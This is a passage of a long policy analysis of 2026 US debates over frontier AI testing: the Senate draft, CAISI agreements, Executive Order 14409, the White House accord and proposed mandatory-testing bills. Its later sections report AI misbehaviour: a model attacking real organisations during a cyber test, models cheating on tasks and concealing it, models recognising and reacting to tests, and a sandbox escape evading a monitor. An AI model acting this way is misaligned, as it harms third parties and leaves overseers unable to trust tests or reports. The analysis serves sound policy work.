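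Under the same power, a product that a developer's customers depended on could become unavailable at short notice, as happened to Anthropic in June. Newsquawk gives no reason for Anthropic's objection. The June experience may explain it, but a company with no such history might have objected too.

Newsquawk's commentary describes the dispute as being over whether the law would be a "reporting cost" or an "operating constraint" for developers. That seems right, and it shows why safety groups would be unlikely to accept Anthropic's position as a compromise. The September letter argued that transparency is not enough unless Congress also sets binding standards. With both of Anthropic's changes, the public would know more about a dangerous model, but the government would have less power to withdraw it.

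### A worked example: a dangerous finding before release

Suppose a developer plans to release its most capable model in three weeks. In its final tests, volunteers with no virology training use the model to plan the production of a dangerous pathogen. They get much further than volunteers who have only a search engine.

The draft would almost certainly apply, because this is one of the most advanced models and biological weapons are the risk that everyone in the talks mentions. But the reported terms would not require the developer to tell Commerce about the result that day, or before release, so it could keep the finding to itself while it worked on a solution.

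However, a developer that released the model unchanged would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable steps, because its own tests had revealed the danger and it had ways to reduce it. The developer trains the model to refuse such requests and adds a program that monitors conversations about pathogens. When it repeats the test, the volunteers do no better than the search-engine group, although one expert tester gets past both safeguards after 40 hours of trying.

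The developer has to judge whether that is good enough. It could restrict the model's biology features to approved laboratories, which would stop most attackers from trying, but it would lose customers. It decides that 40 hours is enough and keeps to its release date.

If the commerce secretary does not ask for proof, the model goes on sale based on the company's own judgement. If the secretary does ask, the company hands over both sets of test results and explains its choice. Government reviewers might also test the model, if negotiators keep that power in the bill. The Commerce Department could conclude that a determined group would be willing to spend 40 hours on a weapon, and block the release. The company could then go to court and argue that its safeguards were at least as strong as its competitors'. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, that argument would help the company but would not settle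 the case.

Suppose the model is released, and two months later someone posts a prompt online that defeats both safeguards in five minutes. The developer's precautions may have been reasonable when it took them, but they no longer work. With an ongoing injunction power, Commerce could try to have the model withdrawn until the developer fixed the problem. If the senators accepted Anthropic's objection, the department might have to rely on the developer to act or turn again to export controls.

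## The dispute over voluntary and mandatory testing in the Senate talks

Thune told Axios on September 23, 2026 that Democrats had two main objections to the Senate draft. Kight (2026) reported in *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* that the draft let companies opt into pre-deployment testing, while Democrats wanted the law to require it. Cantwell also wanted the Commerce Department to have rulemaking authority, the power to write binding rules.

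"Mandatory" testing can take two quite different forms, and a Reuters story published eight days before Kight's suggests the draft may already have contained one of them.

### Opt-in, on-demand and universal testing

Under opt-in testing, government scientists examine a model only if its developer agrees. The developer can also bargain over the terms, such as how long the testers get and whether they see the model without its safeguards. Under on-demand testing, the Commerce Department chooses which models to examine, and their developers have to give it access. Under universal testing, every model that the law covers is tested before release.

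| | Opt-in | On-demand | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether a test happens | The developer | The Commerce Department | Congress, in the statute |
| Can the developer refuse? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the test come before release? | If the developer wants it to | If the department asks in time | Always |
| How a dangerous model could slip through | The developer declines | The department never asks | The testers miss the danger, or the law does not cover the model |

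The weakness of opt-in testing is that developers can decline it, and those whose own results are worrying have the most reason to do so. Publicizing refusals could partly correct this, because customers might assume the worst about companies that refused, and most companies would then agree to a test. But a company can also refuse for innocent reasons, such as a tight release date, and nobody has reported that the draft would require companies to disclose a refusal.

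On-demand testing works more like a tax audit. Tax authorities audit few returns, but the possibility of an audit makes people more careful. This only works if the department is willing to request tests, which it might rarely do under a president who calls the danger a hoax. The department also has to know that a model exists, so on-demand testing before release would need a rule that developers give advance notice.

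Universal testing depends much less on officials' willingness to act, but it needs enough testers. Suppose five developers each release six covered models a year, and a thorough test occupies one team for six weeks. Each team could finish about eight tests a year, so the government would need four teams to run all 30. With only two, nearly half the models would be waiting for a test at the end of the year. Congress would have to decide whether developers could sell those models untested.

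### Which kind of testing the draft contained

Rozen published the first detailed account of the draft on September 11. It covered the duty of care and the blocking power but did not describe a testing provision. Three days later, Kight and colleagues wrote that the bill would make frontier developers "submit to federal oversight", but they did not say whether that included tests.

According to 凤凰网's retelling of the mid-September Reuters story, the commerce secretary could send government reviewers to test a company's products. This would be on-demand testing if the company had no right to refuse. On September 23, Kight reported that testing before release was opt-in.

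Kight was almost certainly describing the newer text, which aides told Roll Call built on the 2023 bill. The article's reference to a bill that Thune introduced with Klobuchar "in past years" and had not yet reintroduced might suggest the 2023 bill itself, but that bill contained no opt-in government test and did not single out frontier models.

Kight also reported that developers would have to report any serious risks with their frontier models and come up with plans to address them. Neither duty appears in the Reuters accounts, and Kight's article gives no details of either.

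Several explanations could reconcile the government reviewers with opt-in testing. The draft may have changed in those eight days, since the senators were still negotiating everything, or the reviewers may have needed the company's consent all along. Most likely, though this is an inference, the two provisions had different purposes. The aide and the lobbyist who described the reviewers also described the secretary's power to request proof of reasonable steps. The secretary may have been able to use the reviewers to check that proof, either before or after a model's release.

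If so, the two sides were closer than the terms "voluntary" and "mandatory" suggest. Both would have accepted that the government could sometimes test a model against its developer's wishes, but they would have disagreed about whether a test had to come before release. That would still be a serious disagreement, because a test after release comes too late if people have already downloaded the model.

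### What Klobuchar and Cantwell wanted

Klobuchar, the lead Democratic negotiator, said in a statement to Reuters on September 11 that she was working toward an agreement that included "requiring developers to work with government experts to verify and test models", as Rozen reported. "Requiring" rules out a purely opt-in system, but Klobuchar did not say that the government would test every model or that testing would happen before release. Because on-demand testing could satisfy her statement, she had room to compromise with Thune and Cruz.

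Cantwell was more specific, writing on X that meaningful legislation would put the most powerful models through "testing by scientists and experts at our national laboratories". They would check whether a model could enable sophisticated cyberattacks or help someone develop biological or nuclear weapons. Her proposal is close to universal testing, although she did not mention timing in the post. It also covers cyberattacks, which Cruz had left out of his description of the bill's scope.

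The national laboratories are Energy Department research centres, some of which design nuclear weapons. They have an advantage over any private tester because much of what makes a nuclear weapon work is classified. A company that asks its model for a bomb design may have no lawful way to check the answer. Cantwell had made a similar case at a summer hearing on AI and telecommunications. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing of Frontier*, she argued that federal agencies must lead testing, drawing on the laboratories and on specialists in cybersecurity, biodefence and nuclear security.

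Her request for rulemaking authority is part of the same dispute over testing. A federal agency normally makes a rule by publishing a proposal, taking public comments and issuing a final version with the force of law. A statute can require a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, but somebody has to decide which questions the testers ask, how much access they get and how much help is too much. Congress could write those details into the law, but they would soon be out of date. Without rules, the department would have to justify each decision separately under the statute's general wording.

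Kight reported that Thune worried about giving the executive branch too much power. Thune's own 2023 bill would have let the same department write binding testing standards, so he can hardly object to rulemaking in principle. But that bill covered only certain uses and did not let the department block a release because of a risk report. An agency has considerably more power if it can both write a standard and block models that fail it. Published rules also bind the officials who apply them, though, and the administration cut off access to Anthropic's models in June without needing an AI-specific rule.

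Cantwell had influence although she was outside the talks. Roll Call reported on September 15 that she had given the negotiators feedback in the past. Eight days later, Thune told Axios that Klobuchar was trying to win over Cantwell and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, as co-sponsors before introducing the bill. Cantwell's support would have helped the bill in the Commerce Committee and on the Senate floor.

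### The September 16 coalition letter

In a letter that ARI published, twenty organisations and five individuals asked Senate leaders for more than Klobuchar had requested. The signatories include Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Institute for Family Studies, and AI safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, signed as individuals.

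They wanted binding government standards and compulsory, independent audits. They cited a summer of incidents involving groups of AI agents, several whistleblowers' accounts, and models that had escaped human oversight and committed computer crimes. They welcomed the companies' voluntary promises of transparency as a step forward, but argued that such promises "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

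Besides testing a finished model with questions and tasks, an audit can check whether the company followed its own safety plan, protected the model from theft and reported its failures. The letter asks for evaluations of "AI development" as well as of models, which suggests that the signatories wanted both audits and model tests. Evaluating development would help address harm that a model causes inside the company while it is still being developed, a problem that tests before release cannot solve.

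The letter is less clear about who should do the auditing. Klobuchar wanted government experts and Cantwell named the national laboratories, but "independent" could also describe a private firm. If the developer chooses and pays that firm, the firm has a reason to keep the developer happy. Government auditors avoid this problem, but they answer to an administration that may want the industry to move fast.

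The reported draft fell short of the letter's demands on preemption and probably on binding standards too. The rulemaking authority Cantwell requested would have largely met the demand for standards.

### The reasons for voluntary testing

Thune told Axios why he opposed rulemaking, but the article contains no reason for making the tests opt-in. The case for opt-in testing has to come largely from what Republicans and companies said about AI regulation in general, so applying their statements to testing is partly inference.

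The reason Republicans gave most openly was competition with China. "I do think we are in a race with China," Thune told reporters on September 14, and he called for a "light touch", as Kight and colleagues reported. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned the next day that the country would lose its edge under a moratorium on AI development, according to Roll Call. But a test is much less drastic than a moratorium. If each test took four weeks, every release would come four weeks later, but the delays would not add up, because the developer could train its next model while testers examined the last one. The developer could also use the new model for its own research during the test. It would lose a month of sales and customer feedback, which could hurt it if its lead was only a few months.

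The delay would be harder to defend if Congress accepted the coalition's request for examinations before internal use. Developers use their newest models to help build the next ones, so a four-week wait could slow research. But some of the most worrying failures also happen during internal use.

Cantwell disagreed that safety and competition conflict. At the summer hearing she argued for moving fast on "the right security layers", partly to advance the country's competitiveness. Her argument is plausible when testing stops a model from helping an enemy attack American networks, but less so when a model passes, because the developer has only lost time.

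Cruz has been hostile to testing requirements of any kind. At an earlier hearing, which was not about the Senate draft, he warned of heavy compliance costs for startups and called official guidance documents "something out of Orwell". IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, described him as seeing testing regimes as unnecessary at best. Cruz also blocked a separate Senate bill that would have made testing mandatory. His worry about startups barely applies to a bill limited to the most advanced models, since very few companies can afford to build them. His distrust of officials who tell engineers what good practice looks like still applies, because it does not depend on a company's size.

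The most serious objection may be that compulsory testing would turn into licensing. In May, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, was at the centre of a dispute over safety reviews like an "FDA for AI", after the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve new drugs before they can be sold. Administration officials had to retreat from the idea, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). Thierer had raised the same fear about the 2023 bill.

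A compulsory test is not a licence if the developer may release the model after the test, whatever the result, unless the government blocks it. Under drug law, by contrast, a company needs approval before it can sell a drug. But if the law forbids release until the testers finish, a staff shortage that delays them has the same effect as a refusal. A fixed deadline, after which the developer may release the model, would prevent that, but some models would be released after a hurried test.

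Companies would have grounds to worry about trade secrets, but this reason is an inference, since none of the negotiators raised it in the September reports. Testers may want a version of the model without its safeguards, to learn what it can do if someone removes them, and a thief would want the same version. Two precautions reduce the risk of a leak but do not remove it. Federal law already makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authorisation, and testers can often work on the developer's own servers, without taking a copy of the model or seeing its training data.

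Another inferred argument is that developers cooperate better when they have a choice. A company that invites testers may answer questions freely and point out where it is worried, while one under orders may respond through its lawyers and provide the minimum. Congress could specify what access testers get, but it cannot make engineers volunteer their suspicions. That is a reason to keep some opt-in testing alongside compulsory tests, although opt-in testing does not help with a developer that never opts in.

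Trump and Johnson went further, arguing that no new law was needed. Johnson said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator from North Carolina, rejected Trump's "hoax" label but also wanted industry to set rules first, with Congress writing some of them into law later. Self-policing is difficult in a competitive market because a company that delays a release for safety loses customers to competitors that don't. Another Republican, Josh Hawley, was glad that the administration was doing some testing informally but told Roll Call he wanted "to put a little more process around it".

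The industry did not unite behind voluntary rules. OpenAI's recommendations in June included mandatory review of models, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Semafor he believed policymakers could reconcile them with Trump's policy (*AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*). "Review" could mean something weaker than a full test, so this does not establish that OpenAI shared Cantwell's position. By mid-September, the industry's increasingly urgent warnings were meeting resistance in Washington, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). A leading developer has commercial reasons to support a testing requirement. If it already submits to government tests, a law would add little to its burden and would oblige its competitors to submit to them too.

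### The talks from March to December 2026

In March the White House still wanted a law passed that year. Michael Kratsios, the director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, called for "a bipartisan piece of legislation that can pass both houses of Congress" (Mueller, *White House doubles down on AI bill*, 2026). Democrats opposed the administration's framework, but later that week Cantwell said she was "committed" to developing a federal standard (AI & Tech Brief, *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework*, 2026). By June she sounded doubtful, beginning her answer with "It's June" when Semafor asked whether Congress could pass something that year.

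The Senate draft gained momentum in the second week of September, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Sources told Gold that the draft was the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027 and that the senators might introduce it the following week. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, urged Congress to put "meaningful action over policy perfection".

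On September 11, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that senators were again divided over how far to go, and that Cantwell had posted her concerns on X. They also had little time, as the House expected to meet for only one more week before the November election and the Senate for three, according to Rozen.

Thune spoke to Klobuchar on Saturday, September 12, and said on his return to Washington that he hoped to reintroduce the bill soon. "Congress has a job to do," he told reporters on September 14. That morning Trump had posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". By the next day Thune wondered publicly whether the bill would get "any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a vote, and several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their weekly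 policy lunch. Cruz said his committee was working hard on a possible markup but needed agreement from both parties.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, responded to the delay by planning to seek unanimous consent on September 16 for a narrower bill, which would require an AI "kill switch" controlled by companies rather than the government. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Kennedy said a broader bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably in the lame-duck session too.

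Thune was more hopeful about the president. He told Kight that he had spoken privately with Trump a few weeks earlier and found him "not really dug in" against guardrails. He thought Trump was reacting to "paranoia and noise around the subject" and wanted companies, rather than Congress or the administration, to work out how to secure their systems. Thune had good reason to present Trump as persuadable, because senators may not want to spend scarce time on a bill they expect him to veto. Kratsios's remarks in March suggest that the White House had once been open to a law, but Trump's public statements in September were flatly hostile.

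Trump's preference may help explain the opt-in provision, if Thune read him correctly. A bill that made developers responsible for their own safeguards and let them decide whether to accept a government test would match the preference Thune described. Compulsory testing would have brought Democratic votes but made a veto more likely. No negotiator has publicly given this as the reason.

On September 29, the day Trump signed a voluntary accord with leading AI companies, Everett and Gold reported that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz and Klobuchar said the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said the senators did not yet have bipartisan agreement and that he was "frustrated by that".

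On the day in October when Cantwell published her framework, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The undated account of Anthropic's objections summarised by Newsquawk probably also dates from October. If so, the senators had come close to a deal again after the standstill, and the main obstacle had shifted from testing to public disclosure and injunctions. If it dates from the summer instead, it would help explain why they had no bill ready in September.

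The November election gave Democrats both chambers of the next Congress. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) report in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Hickok and Rotenberg, who run a policy centre on AI and democracy, criticised Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, for conducting much of the Senate's AI work in private in 2023. Their objection to private work also applies to the Senate draft, which has not been published.

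AI also became an issue in the contest to lead the new majority. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland senator running against Schumer, promised legislation with mandatory, independent evaluation of leading AI companies, Giella (2026) reported on November 23 in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*. He was replying to a letter Hickenlooper had sent four days earlier, which asked the next leader to support "a robust third-party evaluation ecosystem" and consider a select committee on AI, according to Hickenlooper's office. Both proposals allow for private testers, whereas Cantwell had stressed federal ones.

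Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats were debating how to establish guardrails quickly once the next Congress began. The Senate draft could still advance in the lame-duck session until January 3, but the election made a compromise on testing less attractive to Democrats. They had refused an opt-in provision while in the minority and would soon control the committee and the floor.

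Republicans now have more reason to settle, since the next draft will probably require more of companies. But waiting is also risky for Democrats. In the new Congress they will still face a filibuster and a possible veto, and they will have lost Klobuchar as a negotiator.

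## How voluntary government testing has worked

The US government has tested frontier models by agreement with their developers since 2024, which provides some evidence of how the opt-in provision that Democrats rejected would work. Until June 2026, a developer could refuse a test without obvious consequences. Since then, the administration has forced one company to withdraw two models and asked another to hold back a release, so companies that agree to tests may no longer be doing so freely.

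### CAISI's agreements with developers

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. MeriTalk reported that CAISI later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

The agreements let CAISI examine a model before and after its release, mainly for abilities that affect national security. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often provide a version with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the testing can be done on classified systems. NIST did not disclose in the announcement how long the testers have with each model or what a developer must do about a bad result.

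By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST published no results alongside that number. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing, although CAISI's predecessor published reports on one model from each company in late 2024.

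CAISI has been more open about Chinese models. In 2025 it published a comparison of American models with those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The testers made plainly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing a prompt to get past a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of the requests, and the American models with 8%. But anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI did not need the company's consent, and other researchers could repeat the test. For an unreleased American model, the public depends on what CAISI or the developer decides to disclose.

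This makes the opt-in model hard to judge. NIST credits the agreements with "driving voluntary product improvements", but outsiders cannot tell whether any of the 40 evaluations uncovered a serious danger or led a developer to delay a release. Some secrecy about dangerous findings is necessary, but CAISI could still publish how many tests found a serious problem and how many of those problems developers fixed before release.

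Participation has been fairly good, considering that no law required it. Five companies had agreements in May, but Meta and Nvidia, which both develop frontier models, did not, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress.

CAISI may have been renamed again since then. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) named the "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence" as a partner. This is probably CAISI, since "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI.

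### A British test that went wrong

CAISI's UK counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), also works with developers by agreement. Unusually detailed information about one of its tests is public because the test went wrong.

In this test, AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers left the model's internet access on, as a real attacker would, and ran it without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software or services that the victims rely on.

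AISI was testing how well the model could hack when it found that the model would also attack people nobody had told it to attack. A narrow checklist of dangerous skills might have missed this, which is a good argument for letting outside experts test models. But the incident happened in July 2026, after Anthropic had released the model, so the finding came too late to affect the decision to release it.

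The incident also led AISI to pause its highest-risk cyber tests, and it could resume most of its testing only around October 1, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed how it designed them. A voluntary system can cope with such a pause, but under universal testing it would have added to the queue of untested models.

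Testers also have to read what a model did to get its score, because a model that finds a shortcut to the answer has not shown that it can do the task. This review takes far longer than counting successes. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that AISI had tested five frontier models on cyber tasks and found that all five cheated and most did not disclose it when asked.

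### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, giving several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. The published text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has three parts.

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of the model's cyber capabilities.
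2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can, for instance, find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers have the same tool.

The 30 days therefore end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Thirty days is also the maximum, so a developer could offer the government two days and still be within the framework.

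The order's scope is also narrow. It defines covered models by their cyber capabilities, so it would exclude a model that could guide a novice through making a biological virus but was poor at hacking. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work, while the Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through NIST. CAISI has years of experience testing these models but no defined role in the framework.

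The Congressional Research Service said the framework could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declined to take part, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or the review was too short. It also warned that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems would give hackers a new target.

The order expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Developers can refuse to take part, and the order contains no penalty for refusing.

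The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. Several senators wrote to ask for information. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear in mid-October which models the framework covered, who could see it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two should not count as independent criticism.

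There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmarks secret, because they would show foreign hackers which abilities worry the NSA most. That reason does not apply to the testing procedure. Developers need to know how long a review lasts and what happens after a bad result to decide whether to take part, and Congress would need the same information to judge whether the voluntary approach is good enough to put into law.

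### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models and the delay of GPT-5.6

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. The American public lost access to the models as well, probably because an online service can't quickly check the citizenship of all its users. Commerce lifted the controls at the end of the month.

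Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities. On June 26 it announced that, at the government's request, it would start with a small group of trusted partners, whose identities it shared with the government. Sam Altman began his own announcement with "Bad news" and explained that the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, the administration cleared OpenAI for a broad release, according to an Axios report that the Center for American Progress cites.

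The public therefore got GPT-5.6 at least 12 days later than OpenAI had intended, which is less than half the 30 days in the executive order. But OpenAI wrote that it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", as reported by RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Several commentators concluded that the United States now had, in effect, a licensing system for AI models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made the argument on the day of OpenAI's announcement. Its author had predicted when Trump signed the order that the voluntary programme would really be compulsory preapproval, and saw the two June episodes as confirmation. Lee (2026) argued in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the GPT-5.6 delay showed the government was adopting a policy for the whole industry rather than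 singling out Anthropic.

The argument depends on the two episodes together. OpenAI received only a request, but the request was hard to refuse because the government had just taken a competitor's best models off the market, showing that it could and would do so.

The main legal objection is that the president cannot create a licensing system alone. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that a permit requirement would need a basis in an existing or new statute, and that courts would quickly stop one that lacked it. That is a strong argument against reading a licence requirement into the June order, but it offers less protection against export controls, which are authorized by statute. The 2018 law that Commerce normally uses for these controls exempts its decisions from most of the ordinary court review of federal agencies. A developer could still argue that Commerce had exceeded the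 law or violated the Constitution, but it would have a harder case than under the Senate draft, which would reportedly let companies challenge a block in federal court.

Two interventions in one month also do not prove that a system exists. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described them as part of a pattern of case-by-case decisions without clear rules. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the administration's long feud with Anthropic, which began over limits on military use of its models, mattered more than any danger from Fable. If so, the withdrawal shows little about how the government would treat a company it liked.

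"Licensing" is still a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6, because OpenAI had a finished product it wanted to sell and waited until officials agreed. But an applicant for an ordinary licence knows what it has to prove and can appeal a refusal. OpenAI had no published standard to meet, so it faced the delay that opponents of licensing fear without the predictability that licensing is supposed to offer. It is harder to tell whether this arrangement continued after July, because the framework is secret.

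The June episodes also make later cooperation weaker evidence that opt-in testing works. If every leading developer now accepts government tests, that may be because they remember what happened to Anthropic. A president who wanted to speed up AI development could also stop applying this pressure without changing any rules. Under an opt-in statute, the government would then have only the tests that developers welcomed.

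### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House was also considering whether to make the promises binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

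The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company agreed to do.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
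| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These commitments are modest. A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract on December 31 because, as Stan pointed out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The company only has to aim to convene the board committee. None of the five items requires that a particular model be tested before its release or that a company publish its auditor's findings.

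The accord imposes no penalty on a company that misses a deadline, as Faisal (2026) noted in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The White House could criticise the company publicly or fall back on the export controls it used in June. The Federal Trade Commission, which can act against deceptive business practices, might also bring a case against a company that falsely told its customers it had hired an auditor, but a company that openly missed the deadline would not have deceived anyone. The 2023 bill, by contrast, included fines for false certificates.

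Unlike CAISI's tests, the accord covers Meta and Nvidia, but it leaves out Microsoft, which has a CAISI agreement. The audits could also cover companies' internal use of models, but their value will depend largely on how much access the auditors get and whether anyone outside the company sees their conclusions.

### Models that suspect a test

A pre-release test is useful only if the model behaves in it much as it will in ordinary use. That has become harder to assume because frontier models now often detect when someone is testing them, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

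On December 2, 2026, AISI published findings from a study of how well people can oversee AI systems. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's summary. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts. The study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concluded that many of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

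The 96% figure does not show that the results were wrong, because a model can consider whether it is being tested and still behave the same way. Anthropic has tried to measure whether awareness changes what its models do. Its researchers used tools that read a model's internal activity during safety audits, and had a second model assess the readings. The second model classified 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and 36% for the slightly older Opus 5.5, as cases in which the audited model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. But Anthropic offered little or no estimate of whether those choices made the models look safer or more dangerous than they are, as cheema (2026) complained in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* on the forum LessWrong.

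An OpenAI study, Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), examined how AI agents respond when they run into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six models did worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. This differs from the obvious worry that models behave better when they think someone is watching.

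Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference to the results. Telling it what the test was for changed them a great deal, and correct and incorrect explanations moved them in opposite directions. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may continue past a warning because that appears to be what the tester wants. Test results can therefore make a model look safer or less safe than it is, so testers cannot correct for the error by assuming that every model is a little worse than it looks.

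Testers also should not dismiss bad behaviour just because the model thought the situation was fake. AISI's researchers re-created the Mythos 5 incident in simulations and found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in other companies' models and recommends that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

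A failed test is therefore usually more informative than a passed one. A failure shows that the model can do the harmful thing in at least some circumstances, even if it exaggerates how often. A pass is harder to interpret, and some simple arithmetic shows why. If a model misbehaves in a share *p* of its runs, the chance that it gets through *n* independent test runs without misbehaving is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

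A model that misbehaves in one of every 20 real tasks would have about an 11% chance of getting through 43 runs, the number in AISI's cyber test, without misbehaving. With 200 runs, that chance would be far below 1%, so a test of that size would almost certainly catch the misbehavior.

Now suppose the model suspects a test in 96% of those 200 runs, and misbehaves only once in 1,000 runs when it suspects one. Its overall rate of misbehaviour in the test falls to about 0.3%, and its chance of a clean result rises to about 55%, but it is just as dangerous in real use. The one-in-1,000 rate is invented, and OpenAI's results suggest that awareness can also have the opposite effect, but the example shows that running more tests of the same kind may not solve the problem.

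Making the tests mandatory would not stop models from recognising them either, though it would ensure that testers get models that developers would otherwise withhold. Recognition matters most in tests of how a model chooses to behave, such as whether it would escape its test environment. Tests of what a model is *able* to do, such as whether it can help a novice make a pathogen, are less affected, although a model that suspects a test might hold back there too.

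A law that guaranteed testers better access would improve the tests more than one that only required testing. Testers who can read a model's internal activity may notice when it treats a situation as a test, and those who can see records of real use can compare the model's behavior there with its behavior in tests, as OpenAI did. Developers control access to both the internal activity and the records, and a willing developer could also grant that access under a voluntary agreement.

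The limits of testing before release make it more important to monitor models afterwards, but AISI found that this is getting harder too. In one experiment, its researchers had models try to break out of a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, but it still refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

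## Two Senate bills that would make testing mandatory

Two Senate bills would bar developers from refusing a government test. The newer one, sponsored by Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes the bill's main terms. The older one, by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would assign testing to the Energy Department. Its text is public as U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

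| | AI Safety Board bill | Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|
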